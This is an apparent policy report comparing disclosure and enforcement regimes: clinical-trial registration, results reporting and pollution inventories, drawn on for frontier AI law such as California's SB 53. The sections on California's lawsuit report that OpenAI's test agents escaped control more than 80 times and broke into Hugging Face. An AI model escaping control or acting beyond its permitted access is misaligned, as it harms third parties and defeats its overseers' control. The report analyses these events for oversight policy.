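The 12 later trials with a benefit on some other outcome are the best evidence for registration. If their investigators had been free to choose an outcome afterwards, almost half of the later trials could have claimed success, close to the 57% that did before 2000. Outcome switching could therefore have produced the earlier results, though this doesn't show that it did. Seven of the early articles named no primary outcome, so readers can't tell from them what the investigators had set out to test.

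Very large trials also tend to produce disappointing results for other reasons. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) found that only 33 of 120 mega-trials significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome, and that mega-trials tended to have less favourable results than the smaller trials before them. Registration probably contributed to the fall in positive results among the heart trials, but a drop from 57% to 8% is too large to attribute to registration alone.

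### Registered and unregistered trials from the same period

Comparing trials of similar treatments from the same years removes some of these explanations. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) compared 322 trials from 67 meta-analyses, which pool trials of the same question. The treatment looked better in trials registered late or not at all. Their odds ratios, which compare the odds of a bad outcome with and without the treatment, were 19% lower on average. But the margin of error ran from 35% lower to 2% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. The late and unregistered trials also tended to be smaller, and small trials often show larger effects anyway.

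Other studies have had mixed results. In *Association Between Trial Registration and Positive Study Findings*, Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues (2017) found little evidence that registered trials were less likely to report positive results. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* (2019) found significant results in 58% of acupuncture trials registered in advance and 51% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. However, *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* (2026), a review of exercise after knee replacement, found smaller effects in trials registered in advance.

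The results are mixed partly because registration isn't random. Careful researchers are more likely to register, but so are drug companies, which are also more likely to report favourable results. These two tendencies bias the comparison in opposite directions.

### When the sponsor makes the drug

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) uses a better comparison. Different organisations often test the same pair of psychiatric drugs against each other, so only the funder changes. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing it with its rival Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three with other funding.

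Paroxetine, the antidepressant in the lawsuit against GlaxoSmithKline, shows how the calculation works. In trials that the manufacturer funded or was otherwise involved in, 47% of patients responded to paroxetine and 31% to a placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In trials without the manufacturer's involvement, 25% responded to paroxetine and 23% to a placebo, an advantage of 2 points. The difference linked to sponsorship is therefore 14 points.

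Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own manufacturer was involved. Differences in dose, trial length and patients' characteristics explained little of this, but Oostrom estimates that including all unpublished trials would shrink the sponsorship effect by 50% to 90%. This range depends on strong assumptions, because she had to guess the results of missing trials from the few unpublished ones she could find.

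The sponsorship effect was significantly smaller after the journals' 2005 rule. It was also smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones, though that evidence is weaker because only 12% of the sample was registered. But Congress also began requiring sponsors to post results in 2007, and attitudes to openness were changing. Oostrom's results are good evidence that greater openness reduced the bias, but they can't separate the effect of advance registration from that of the duty to post results.

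### Suspicious patterns in posted results

If researchers nudge their results over the 5% significance threshold, an unusually large number should fall just past it, much as companies bunch just below a reporting threshold. *The distribution of probability values in medical abstracts* (2015) found such an excess in journal articles. In *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020) looked for the same excess in 12,621 primary-outcome results from 4,977 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov and found none.

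The researchers did find a jump in the number of results at the threshold for statistical significance in phase 3 trials (the large, late trials that regulators rely on) run by smaller companies. Past that threshold, results remained more common than expected, which suggests that some companies had left out results that were not statistically significant.

Company-funded trials also produced significant results more often in phase 3 (71%) than in phase 2 (46%). Some of this gap is expected, because companies drop many drugs that do badly in phase 2. Adda and colleagues matched each drug's trials across the two phases and estimated that this selection explained about 85% of the gap for the ten largest companies, but only 29% for the smaller ones. Phase 3 trials are usually larger and so better at detecting real effects, which could explain some of the rest. But that applies to the large companies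 too, and selection left only about 15% of their gap unexplained.

Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, then split similar data by the date of registration. Among trials registered after they had started, results that just reached significance at the 5% level were 54% more common than results that just missed it. Trials registered on time showed no significant jump at that threshold. Secondary outcomes, which matter less for a drug's approval, showed no jump in either group.

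The difference remained when they compared trials by the same sponsor, so it can't be explained simply by honest companies registering on time. But it is fragile, because it weakens when the comparison includes results further from the line, and the data cover only the 9.5% of eligible trials that had posted an exact figure. Still, this is the most direct evidence that the timing of registration matters, and it points to a weakness in a rule that accepts late entries.

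### Checking articles against their registry entries

Registering a trial's outcomes constrains researchers only if someone compares the registry entry with the published article. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) spent six weeks in late 2015 checking every trial in five leading medical journals against its original protocol, or against its registry entry if there was no protocol. They sent the journal a correction letter whenever they found a mismatch.

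Of the 67 trials, 58 needed a letter. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes that were not declared as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article disclosed the change. The reporting guidelines that the journals were listed as endorsing allow such disclosed changes.

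The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all of theirs. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* put all of theirs online, but they had received only seven between them.

Some of the editors' replies were weak. The *New England Journal* wrote that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, a task that had taken the team one to seven hours per trial. It also said it had no space for every planned outcome, although articles routinely included unplanned ones. *JAMA* regarded errors in registry entries mainly as a problem for the people who run the registries.

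Editors at *Annals* made a better argument, that the original plan may be wrong and that advance specification "is not an altar at which to worship". Investigators do sometimes learn midway that a scale is unreliable. That is a reason to let them change the plan, but it doesn't justify hiding the change. Another fair criticism is that the project counted a missing minor outcome as a breach even if it had no effect on the conclusions, so the 87% of trials that needed letters should not be read as the share with misleading conclusions. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review in which a typical study found discrepancies in the primary outcomes of 31% of trials. In the studies that also examined the direction of the changes, outcome switching favoured significant results about half the time.

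The problem hasn't gone away. In *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, Cristea, Naudet and colleagues found that only 53% of a random sample of 130 trials published in 2024 had been registered in advance, even with a month's grace. Of those, 35% had substantially changed their primary outcomes by publication. The journals' rule is hard to enforce. According to *Registration in Clinical Trials* (2025), the editors' committee has stopped listing the journals that say they follow its recommendations, because many did not and it couldn't easily check.

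### Ways round registration

Each way round the rule leaves a trace if the registry collects the right information.

| Way round | How it works | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Late registration | The sponsor registers when it may already have seen results; late entries in the 2024 sample came a median of 632 days after the start | A submission date that the registry sets itself, next to the trial's start date |
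| Vague outcomes | The entry says "anxiety" and leaves the scale and calculation open | Separate required fields for each detail, which staff check before accepting the entry |
| Edits after the fact | The sponsor changes the entry to match the results | A public history of every version, with dates |
| Conflicting entries | The sponsor records different outcomes in different places; COMPare found three sets for one trial | One trial number that links all registries and the protocol |
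| Trials outside the rule | The sponsor never registers, or the trial is of an exempt type, such as phase 1 | Lists of trials from ethics committees and funders, which outsiders can compare with the registry |

The history of changes is the most important of these features. Suppose a sponsor registers a trial with anxiety at 12 weeks as the primary outcome. The last patient finishes in June. In September the sponsor changes the primary outcome to anxiety at 6 weeks, and later publishes an article about that result. The current entry matches the article, so a reader who checks only the current entry will find nothing wrong. The history shows that the sponsor changed the outcome three months after it had all the data.

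ClinicalTrials.gov keeps every version, but Decker and Ottaviani note that its main page shows the latest one and does not display the earlier ones prominently. A better design would put the original outcome beside the current one. It would also require the sponsor to give a reason for each change and state whether anyone had seen results by treatment group before the change, since dates alone can't show that. Even with this history, only an inspector with access to the enrolment records could detect a false start date.

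### What to fix in advance and what to leave open

Registering a title and a rough outcome may not be enough. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, studied 15,992 test statistics from economics experiments. Decker and Ottaviani, summarising an earlier version, report that registration alone made no difference to signs of p-hacking, but studies with a complete analysis plan had fewer of them. ClinicalTrials.gov doesn't require such a plan at registration. American sponsors must submit one with their results, but by then the public can't tell what the plan said at the start.

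Before the first result comes in, the sponsor should publicly fix:

- the treatments it will compare and the people it will study;
- the primary outcome, down to the scale, the calculation and the time point;
- the number of participants and the rule for stopping early, because repeated looks at the data give chance more opportunities;
- the main analysis, including how it will treat people who drop out;
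- the result that will count as a success.

If a trial needs several primary outcomes, the sponsor can set a stricter significance threshold for each one. With five independent outcomes each tested at 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 4.9%, about the same as for a single outcome tested at 5%.

Almost nothing else needs to be fixed in advance. Researchers should be free to examine other outcomes, try new methods and look for groups of patients who respond differently, as long as they label these findings as exploratory. Decker and Ottaviani warn that very strict rules could discourage researchers from following up interesting ideas. Sponsors must also report unexpected harms, even if they hadn't planned to look for them. If a trial of an anxiety drug unexpectedly shows that patients sleep better, the company can publish that finding, then register a new trial with sleep as the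 primary outcome.

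## Checking the reports and enforcing the duty to report

A public history of changes is useful only if companies file their reports and the reports are true. Missing and false reports need different remedies. Anyone with a list of the reports due can spot a missing one, but to detect a false one, someone has to check it against the facts.

### Trials that never report

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, followed 4,209 trials whose results were due under the 2007 law. Sponsors submitted results on time for only 41% of them. By September 2019, sponsors had submitted results for 64%, leaving more than 1,500 trials unreported.

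The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities, hospitals and similar sponsors. Sponsors with many trials also did far better than those with few. Companies usually have the most to lose from a bad result, so this pattern suggests that much of the problem is disorganisation rather than concealment. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, blame missed deadlines, staff turnover and unclear responsibility, and point out that some sponsors no longer exist. Their explanation fits the data, although they are lawyers writing for sponsors and might be expected to offer it. Still, a company with a good average record may be withholding the result that matters most.

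DeVito and colleagues' research group in Oxford also runs the FDAAA TrialsTracker, a public website that names the sponsor of each overdue trial and totals the fines the government could have imposed. Naming sponsors may not have been enough, because compliance did not improve between July 2018 and the end of the study.

The FDA first sends a sponsor a private warning, called a pre-notice, then a public notice of noncompliance, and can then seek a fine. According to Wicks and Clissold, it had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. It is not publicly known to have fined anyone. The pre-notices seem to work, since Ramachandran, Morten and Ross reported in *JAMA* in 2021 that most recipients of the early ones went on to post their results. But 232 pre-notices in 13 years is about 18 a year, far too few for the number of trials with missing results.

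The law also gives sponsors a reason to wait, because the large daily fines start only 30 days after a formal notice. A sponsor can ignore the deadline for years and still avoid those fines by posting its results when the notice arrives. Even if sponsors ignored the notices too, the average fine would be small. A year of daily fines at $14,000 comes to about $5 million, and if eight sponsors out of 3,000 paid that much, the average across all 3,000 would be less than $14,000.

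### The FDA's messages to 2,200 sponsors

On 30 March 2026 the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers about over 3,000 trials. It had found no results for 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the law. This is lower than the 36% that DeVito and colleagues found in 2019, but the two samples differ, so the improvement may not be real. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, suggested that some sponsors were hiding unfavourable results.

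Citeline, which sells clinical trial data and services, says the FDA appears to have sent reminders to some sponsors who had done nothing wrong, because they had valid certificates for a delay or their results were still going through the registry's quality checks. The FDA could have avoided much of this by excluding sponsors with certificates, which the registry records and the Oxford tracker already takes into account. One mistaken reminder does little harm, but sponsors who get several will stop reading them.

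The messages asked for voluntary compliance and set no penalty. By late April the total number of formal notices was still eight. Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals heightened enforcement focus on ClinicalTrials.gov compliance* says the messages may be a sign of tougher enforcement, but it is not yet clear how many recipients posted their results.

For frontier AI, the most useful feature of a registry is its list of the reports that are due. When a developer releases a model, anyone can check whether a transparency report came with it. But outsiders often cannot tell that an incident report is missing, because only the company knows there was an incident.

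### Finding false pollution figures

The EPA lets plants estimate their releases, so a false figure in the Toxics Release Inventory may be a lie, a mistake or a poor estimate. Researchers have looked for all three by comparing the figures with independent measurements and checking for patterns that honestly reported figures would not have.

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the releases that plants reported with the concentrations that EPA air monitors measured. The plants reported large reductions that did not always show up in the monitor readings. Suppose the plants around a monitor report that they have halved their emissions of a chemical, but its concentration in the air falls by only 10%. The gap might exist because cars or small businesses that don't have to report also emit the chemical, or because the wind changed. Those explanations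 are less convincing if the same gap appears at many monitors over several years.

The researchers also tested the figures against Benford's law. In many sets of numbers that range from very small to very large, the share that begin with the digit *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), which is about 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. People who invent numbers tend to start too many of them with high digits, so a set that departs from the pattern should be checked further.

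The monitor readings followed Benford's law, the expected pattern of first digits, but the plants' figures for lead and nitric acid did not. De Marchi and Hamilton suspected that plants were misreporting these two heavily regulated chemicals. The mismatch could also have innocent causes. Plants may round their estimates, and for small releases of many chemicals they may report a range, which the EPA converts to a midpoint of 5, 250 or 750 pounds. That adds extra 5s, 2s and 7s as first digits. Inspectors can use a digit test to decide where to look, but it can't show that a particular plant cheated.

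*The Toxic Release Inventory: Fact or Fiction?* (Koehler and Spengler, 2007) examined one industry, primary aluminium smelting, and found that its reported figures were unreliable. Studying one industry helps because a plant's output and equipment suggest roughly what it should emit. If two smelters use the same process and make the same amount of metal, but one reports a tenth of the other's emissions, an inspector can ask why.

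The better way to check AI reports is to compare them with an independent measurement, which means having someone other than the developer run the test again. Digit tests won't help much. There are few developers, and test scores mostly lie between 0 and 100, so Benford's law does not apply.

### The complaints against OpenAI

The first public allegations under SB 53 came from the Midas Project, a small non-profit that monitors AI companies. It compared documents that OpenAI had published, so it needed no inside information.

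In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said that this level required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed the model could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy.

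A second complaint followed in September. In May, OpenAI had published another document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the law's requirements. In it, OpenAI said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found no such tiers in the system cards for the next three releases (the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra).

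OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices fit specific legal requirements. It had published assessments under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. But according to the Midas Project, that framework doesn't assess loss of control, so assessments under it can't fully replace the missing tiers.

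The September complaint is much stronger than the February one because it can be tested by checking whether the system cards include the tier ratings, whereas the February complaint depends on how an ambiguous sentence is read. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but it would still have to explain why it left them out, since SB 53 requires the transparency report to summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's reply doesn't address this directly. A court would have to decide whether the omission broke the law.

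The case also shows that SB 53 gives developers, who write their own frameworks, a reason to promise less. OpenAI was open to the complaint because it had promised something specific. If its framework had said only that it would "consider relevant risks", the Midas Project would have found nothing missing. To stop developers from promising less, legislators would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks, such as a stated risk level for every listed category.

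### What California's lawsuit rests on

In February, the California attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating OpenAI. It announced a formal investigation in September, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. At the end of September it served a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

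Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two legal bases, neither of which is SB 53:

- the Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code, section 17200 and following), which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices;
- section 3494 of the Civil Code, which allows public officials to have a public nuisance stopped.

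SB 53 could still matter, because breaking another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But the suit mainly concerns how OpenAI tested its models and what it told the public. Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards during testing, missed signs that its agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies and misled people about its precautions. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). SB 53 lets him seek a civil penalty, mostly for failures to publish, report or follow a framework.

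The legislature had also weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to a California Assembly analysis, the amendments limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm, exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In August 2026, OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

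According to the complaint, OpenAI told Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta says OpenAI refused to give details of all these incidents and answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI replies that he is singling it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since July. Those reports may be valuable, but OpenAI decided what went into them. If Bonta's account is right, the state had to investigate just to learn how many incidents there were.

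People outside government can't sue under SB 53, but some have tried using the Unfair Competition Law instead. On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). That law generally requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for groups whose main concern is a future catastrophe.

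### Spot checks

The main ways of enforcing a reporting duty catch different failures:

| Method | Best at catching | Main weakness | Position in frontier AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot checks | False or selectively reported results | The inspector needs access and technical skill | The EU's AI Office can evaluate models; SB 53 sets up no inspections |
| Outside auditors | Missing records and departures from the framework | The auditor may depend on the company for work | Illinois requires audits from 2028; a new California bill would assign evaluators |
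| Whistleblowers | Facts that never reach a report | Staff risk their careers | SB 53 protects some employees |
| Signed attestation | Careless or knowingly false statements | Prosecutors must show what the signer knew | SB 53 bans misleading statements but requires no signature |
| Daily fines | Late and missing reports | They do nothing about a false report filed on time | New York and Illinois charge $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement |

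An inspector can catch false reports by repeating only a sample of a developer's tests. Suppose a developer reports 100 results, five of them false, and an inspector repeats 20 of the tests, chosen at random. The chance of missing all five false results is (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96), or about 32%, so the chance of finding at least one is about 68%. If only one result is false, the chance of finding it is 20%. Random checks are therefore good at catching developers who repeatedly falsify results, but they will often miss a single false result. An inspector can improve the odds by always checking the results that would change a decision, such as whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and choosing the rest at random.

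The developer must not know in advance which tests the inspector will rerun. It must also keep the exact version of the model it tested, because otherwise a different result may mean only that the model has changed. Some AI tests also give different results on each run, so the inspector needs to know how many attempts the developer made and which settings it used before calling a reported result false.

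### Auditors and who hires them

The best evidence on auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 factories. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it.

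For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most, but it is good evidence that an auditor's independence depends on who chooses, pays and checks the auditor.

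California legislators are considering this approach for AI. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would amend SB 53. According to her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the state would assign independent evaluators to work inside large developers. Developers would have to assess a model's catastrophic risk before using it internally, and Cal OES could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it. Mowshowitz (2026) supports the bill in the commentary *RTFB*, subject to technical fixes, and notes that the attorney general is a co-sponsor.

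An evaluator who works inside the company could see a failed test before the company decides how to describe it, whereas the Illinois auditor, who comes once a year, will mostly see what the company kept. But evaluators inside the company will also handle secrets that rivals and foreign governments want, and they may come to sympathise with the people they work beside or hope for a job there. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, moves them to another site after at most about seven years. AI evaluators should probably rotate sooner, and wait some time before a developer can hire them.

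California would also have to find enough qualified people. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on SB 53, lists evaluation capacity among the things the state needs to strengthen. A separate proposal, AB 1405, would make AI auditors enrol with the state and follow accepted industry standards, according to a 2025 California Senate analysis. The state would keep reports about an auditor for as long as the auditor stayed enrolled and for ten years afterwards. These records would help companies and officials avoid bad auditors, but they wouldn't increase the number of good ones.

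### Whistleblowers

Employees are more likely than auditors to expose a corporate fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. In health care, where employees can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, they exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, but rewards are a plausible reason for much of the gap, because they can compensate whistleblowers, who often lose their jobs.

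SB 53 protects employees whose work involves critical safety risks and exempts their reports from the public records law, but it offers no reward. The legislature removed contractors from the protection, according to the California Assembly analysis. This is a serious gap because AI developers often hire outsiders to test their models. An outside tester may have the best evidence that a developer left a bad result out of its report, but would not be protected under SB 53. Bauer-Kahan says AB 1 would strengthen the protections.

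Employees can only report what they can recognise as a breach. An engineer who knows that the framework requires a loss-of-control rating can see when the rating is missing. If the framework promises only "appropriate" testing, she may disagree with her manager about whether the testing was appropriate, but she cannot point to a clear breach.

### Signatures

A signed attestation makes a named person responsible for a report. Drug companies must file Form FDA 3674 with certain marketing applications to certify that they have met their ClinicalTrials.gov duties. Knowingly making a false statement on the form is a crime, although Hogan Lovells considers prosecution highly unlikely. The form still gives companies some reason to comply, because they need it when they want something valuable from the FDA. A manager who has to sign it will probably ask whether anyone has posted the trial results.

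A signature has little effect by itself. A well-known 2012 study claimed that people were more honest when they signed a form at the top instead of the bottom. The same researchers later failed to replicate the result, and the journal retracted the study in 2021 after other researchers found that some of its data were fabricated.

A senior executive at an AI developer could sign specific statements that the report lists every test the framework required, that it includes the unfavourable results, and that the released model is the one the company tested. These statements are easier to prove false than a general promise that the report is "accurate". The executive should also name the people who supplied the evidence, so that an investigator knows whom to question.

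### Fines large enough to notice

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its securities filing. That is about $128,000 a minute, so SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million equals about eight minutes of revenue. The daily fine of $1,000 in New York and Illinois equals about half a second of revenue. In the EU, a fine of 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion at the same rate of revenue.

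SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. It might count the three releases without tiers in the Midas Project's September complaint as three violations, for a maximum of $3 million. If it counted each of the four missing ratings separately for each release, there would be 12 violations and a maximum of $12 million, or about an hour and a half of revenue for a company of Anthropic's size.

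Economists often assume that a fine deters a company from concealing something only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection is greater than what the company gains by concealing it. With a one in four chance of detection, a $1 million fine deters concealment worth less than $250,000. A developer could gain far more than that by releasing a major model even a day earlier.

Companies also care about bad publicity, lost customers and lawsuits, and even a small fine can matter if it comes with an official finding that the company lied. But legislators shouldn't count on these pressures, since OpenAI has kept releasing models through two public allegations and an investigation.

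Very large fines could make the reports less useful, because a developer facing a $2 billion penalty for any mistake would have its lawyers remove every specific claim. One way to avoid this is to punish lateness and dishonesty differently. Late reports could incur a modest daily fine based on revenue. The fine would start automatically soon after the deadline, whereas the FDA's large fines start only after a notice. A fine of 0.1% of daily revenue would be about $185,000 a day for Anthropic. The highest penalties would be for knowingly false statements and for hiding results, and a company that corrected its own error before anyone else found it would pay little or nothing.

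## Telling real change from change on paper

Companies can report truthfully and on time without changing anything they do. The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) looks like the best proof that a reporting law can change what companies do. Reported releases fell by 45% between 1988 and 1995, and Fung and O'Rourke, in *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up*, credited the inventory with the reduction. By 2005 reported releases had fallen by 58%, according to *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*. In EPA figures that include industries added later, reported releases fell by 54% from 1998 to 2023, while the American economy grew by 74%.

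Nobody disputes that the reported numbers fell. The dispute is over how much pollution fell with them, and whether the inventory was the reason.

### What a fall in reported releases can mean

A single site or a change in reporting standards can reverse the direction of the national total. In 2002 reported releases rose by 5%, but Reason Foundation's *Toxic Activism* traces the rise to one copper smelter, which closed that year and had to report the waste from its demolition. Without the smelter, releases fell by 3%. In 2004 reported releases fell, but according to OMB Watch's *EPA Releases 2004 Toxic Release Inventory, Draws Questionable Conclusions*, this was mainly because a change in reporting standards had lowered the mining industry's figures, and releases otherwise rose slightly. Reason is a free-market think tank and OMB Watch campaigned for stricter regulation, so each picked the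 correction that suited its position, but both corrections are reasonable.

Total releases fell by 21% between 2013 and 2022, and EPA's *Trends in Releases* attributes most of this to metal mines putting less waste on land. How much waste the mines produce depends partly on the ore they are digging.

At a single plant, a lower figure can have at least six explanations:

| Explanation | Example | Effect on pollution | What would reveal it |
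|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner production | The plant washes parts with soap and water instead of a solvent | Falls | Purchases of the chemical per unit of output |
| Relabelled waste | The plant reports sludge as recycled instead of dumped, though the same contractor treats it in the same way | None | Records from the site that receives it |
| New estimation method | The plant adopts a lower emission factor | None | The name and version of the method |
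| Closure or lower output | The company moves production to another country | Falls locally, may rise elsewhere | Production and import figures |
| Substitution | The plant switches to a solvent that is not on the list | Depends on the new solvent | Purchases of unlisted chemicals |
| Dropping below the threshold | The plant uses slightly less of the chemical and stops reporting | Almost none | Figures on use from plants below the threshold |

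The Hampshire Research Institute telephoned plants to find out which of their reported reductions in toxic releases were real. *Are Toxics Release Inventory Reductions Real?* (Natan and Miller, 1998) found that changes in operations and production explained some of the reductions, while others existed only on paper. A telephone survey probably understates the paper reductions, since few managers want to tell a stranger that a reduction came from a new formula for estimating releases.

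### Plants that drop below the threshold

Suppose ten plants each use 10,500 pounds of a solvent a year and release 2,000 pounds of it. The reporting threshold is 10,000 pounds of use, so all ten must report, and their reported releases total 20,000 pounds. The next year, each plant uses 9,900 pounds and releases 1,900, so none has to report. Reported releases fall from 20,000 pounds to zero, while true releases fall by 5%, to 19,000 pounds.

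National data can't show how often this happens, because the TRI doesn't collect how much of a chemical each plant uses. Massachusetts does, and it also asks plants why they stopped reporting a chemical. *What do we really know?* (Bennear 2008) used these records to estimate the missing releases. Between 1990 and 1999, plants stopped reporting a chemical 3,758 times. They gave a reason in about a third of these cases. In two-thirds of the cases with a reason, the plant still used the chemical, but in an amount below the threshold.

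Bennear predicted the reasons for the remaining cases, mainly from how close each plant had been to the threshold and how much it had released. The size of the decline then depends on what those plants released after they stopped reporting:

| Assumption about plants that dropped below the threshold | Fall in releases at the plants' own sites, 1990–1999 |
|---|---|
| They released nothing | 76% |
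| Their releases kept shrinking at the average rate for plants that still reported | 68% |
| They released the last reported amount every year | 43% |

People who simply add up the reported figures unknowingly make the first assumption. Moving from the first assumption to the third removes roughly 40% of the decline. Bennear's figure of "up to 40%" comes from this worst case. On the middle assumption, thresholds explain only about a tenth of the decline in on-site releases, or about a third if the comparison includes waste sent elsewhere and starts in 1991.

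Thresholds may distort rankings even more. When Bennear sorted plants into four groups from cleanest to dirtiest, up to 45% of them could have been in the wrong group.

*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* concludes that the national reductions were largely "paper changes". The Massachusetts figures don't support such a strong claim, since on-site releases fell by 43% even in the worst case. But Bennear corrected only for the reporting threshold, so a plant that relabelled its waste or changed its formula would still look cleaner in her estimates.

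### Why the TRI is hard to evaluate

Even if pollution really fell, the TRI may not have caused it. Plants first reported for 1987, and there are no comparable national figures from before then. If releases were already falling by 6% a year and had continued at that rate, they would have dropped by 35% between 1988 and 1995 without any new law. The TRI would then be responsible for at most 10 points of the 45-point drop.

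Other rules took effect at about the same time as TRI reporting. Congress tightened controls on toxic air pollutants in 1990, and governments phased out solvents that destroy the ozone layer, some of which were on the TRI list. Bui found that ordinary limits on other pollutants at refineries also reduced toxic ones. Evaluators can't easily separate the effects of these rules from the effect of reporting, because they have no figures from plants that don't report to compare with those that do.

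Comparing states offers a partial substitute, since some did more with the data than others. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp (2008), in *Information Disclosure Policy*, found that when states merely passed the data on, plants released fewer pounds but health risks hardly changed. Risks fell significantly where states processed the data for readers. Those states may also regulate more strictly, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it is another reason not to judge the law by pounds alone.

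### Carbon emissions in the United States and Britain

Greenhouse-gas reporting is easier to evaluate because some emissions data already existed when the reporting laws began. Since 2010 the EPA has required most American sites that emit more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide or its equivalent a year to report their emissions, which it publishes. The scheme doesn't limit emissions.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) compared power plants that had to report with plants that did not, using a federal database that covered both groups from 2004 to 2018. The reporting plants cut their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity by about 7% relative to the others, some by switching from coal or oil to gas. Gas was becoming cheaper at the time, which may have affected large reporting plants and small exempt ones differently.

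The companies that owned the plants showed no clear reduction in emissions overall. At plants exempt from reporting whose owners also had reporting plants, emission rates rose by 25% or 56%, depending on the statistical model. Yang and colleagues conclude that companies shifted emissions to the exempt plants.

Some shifting is plausible, but the evidence that it cancelled the reduction is weak. About 93% of the company-level observations come from owners with at least one reporting plant, which leaves only around 50 from other owners for comparison. The margin of error on the company-wide result is wide enough to include a cut of 6% or 7%. A full offset also fits poorly with the quantities involved. A plant that emits a million tonnes and cuts this by 7% saves 70,000 tonnes. An exempt plant must start reporting once it reaches 25,000 tonnes, so absorbing that saving would take at least three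 exempt plants, starting from nothing, and the average company in the sample owned 1.4.

The choice of measure matters too. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues found that companies covered by the same American scheme improved their carbon intensity (emissions relative to the size of the business) more than other companies did, but their total emissions did not improve significantly more. A growing company can easily lower its carbon intensity without lowering its total emissions, and the climate benefits only if total emissions fall.

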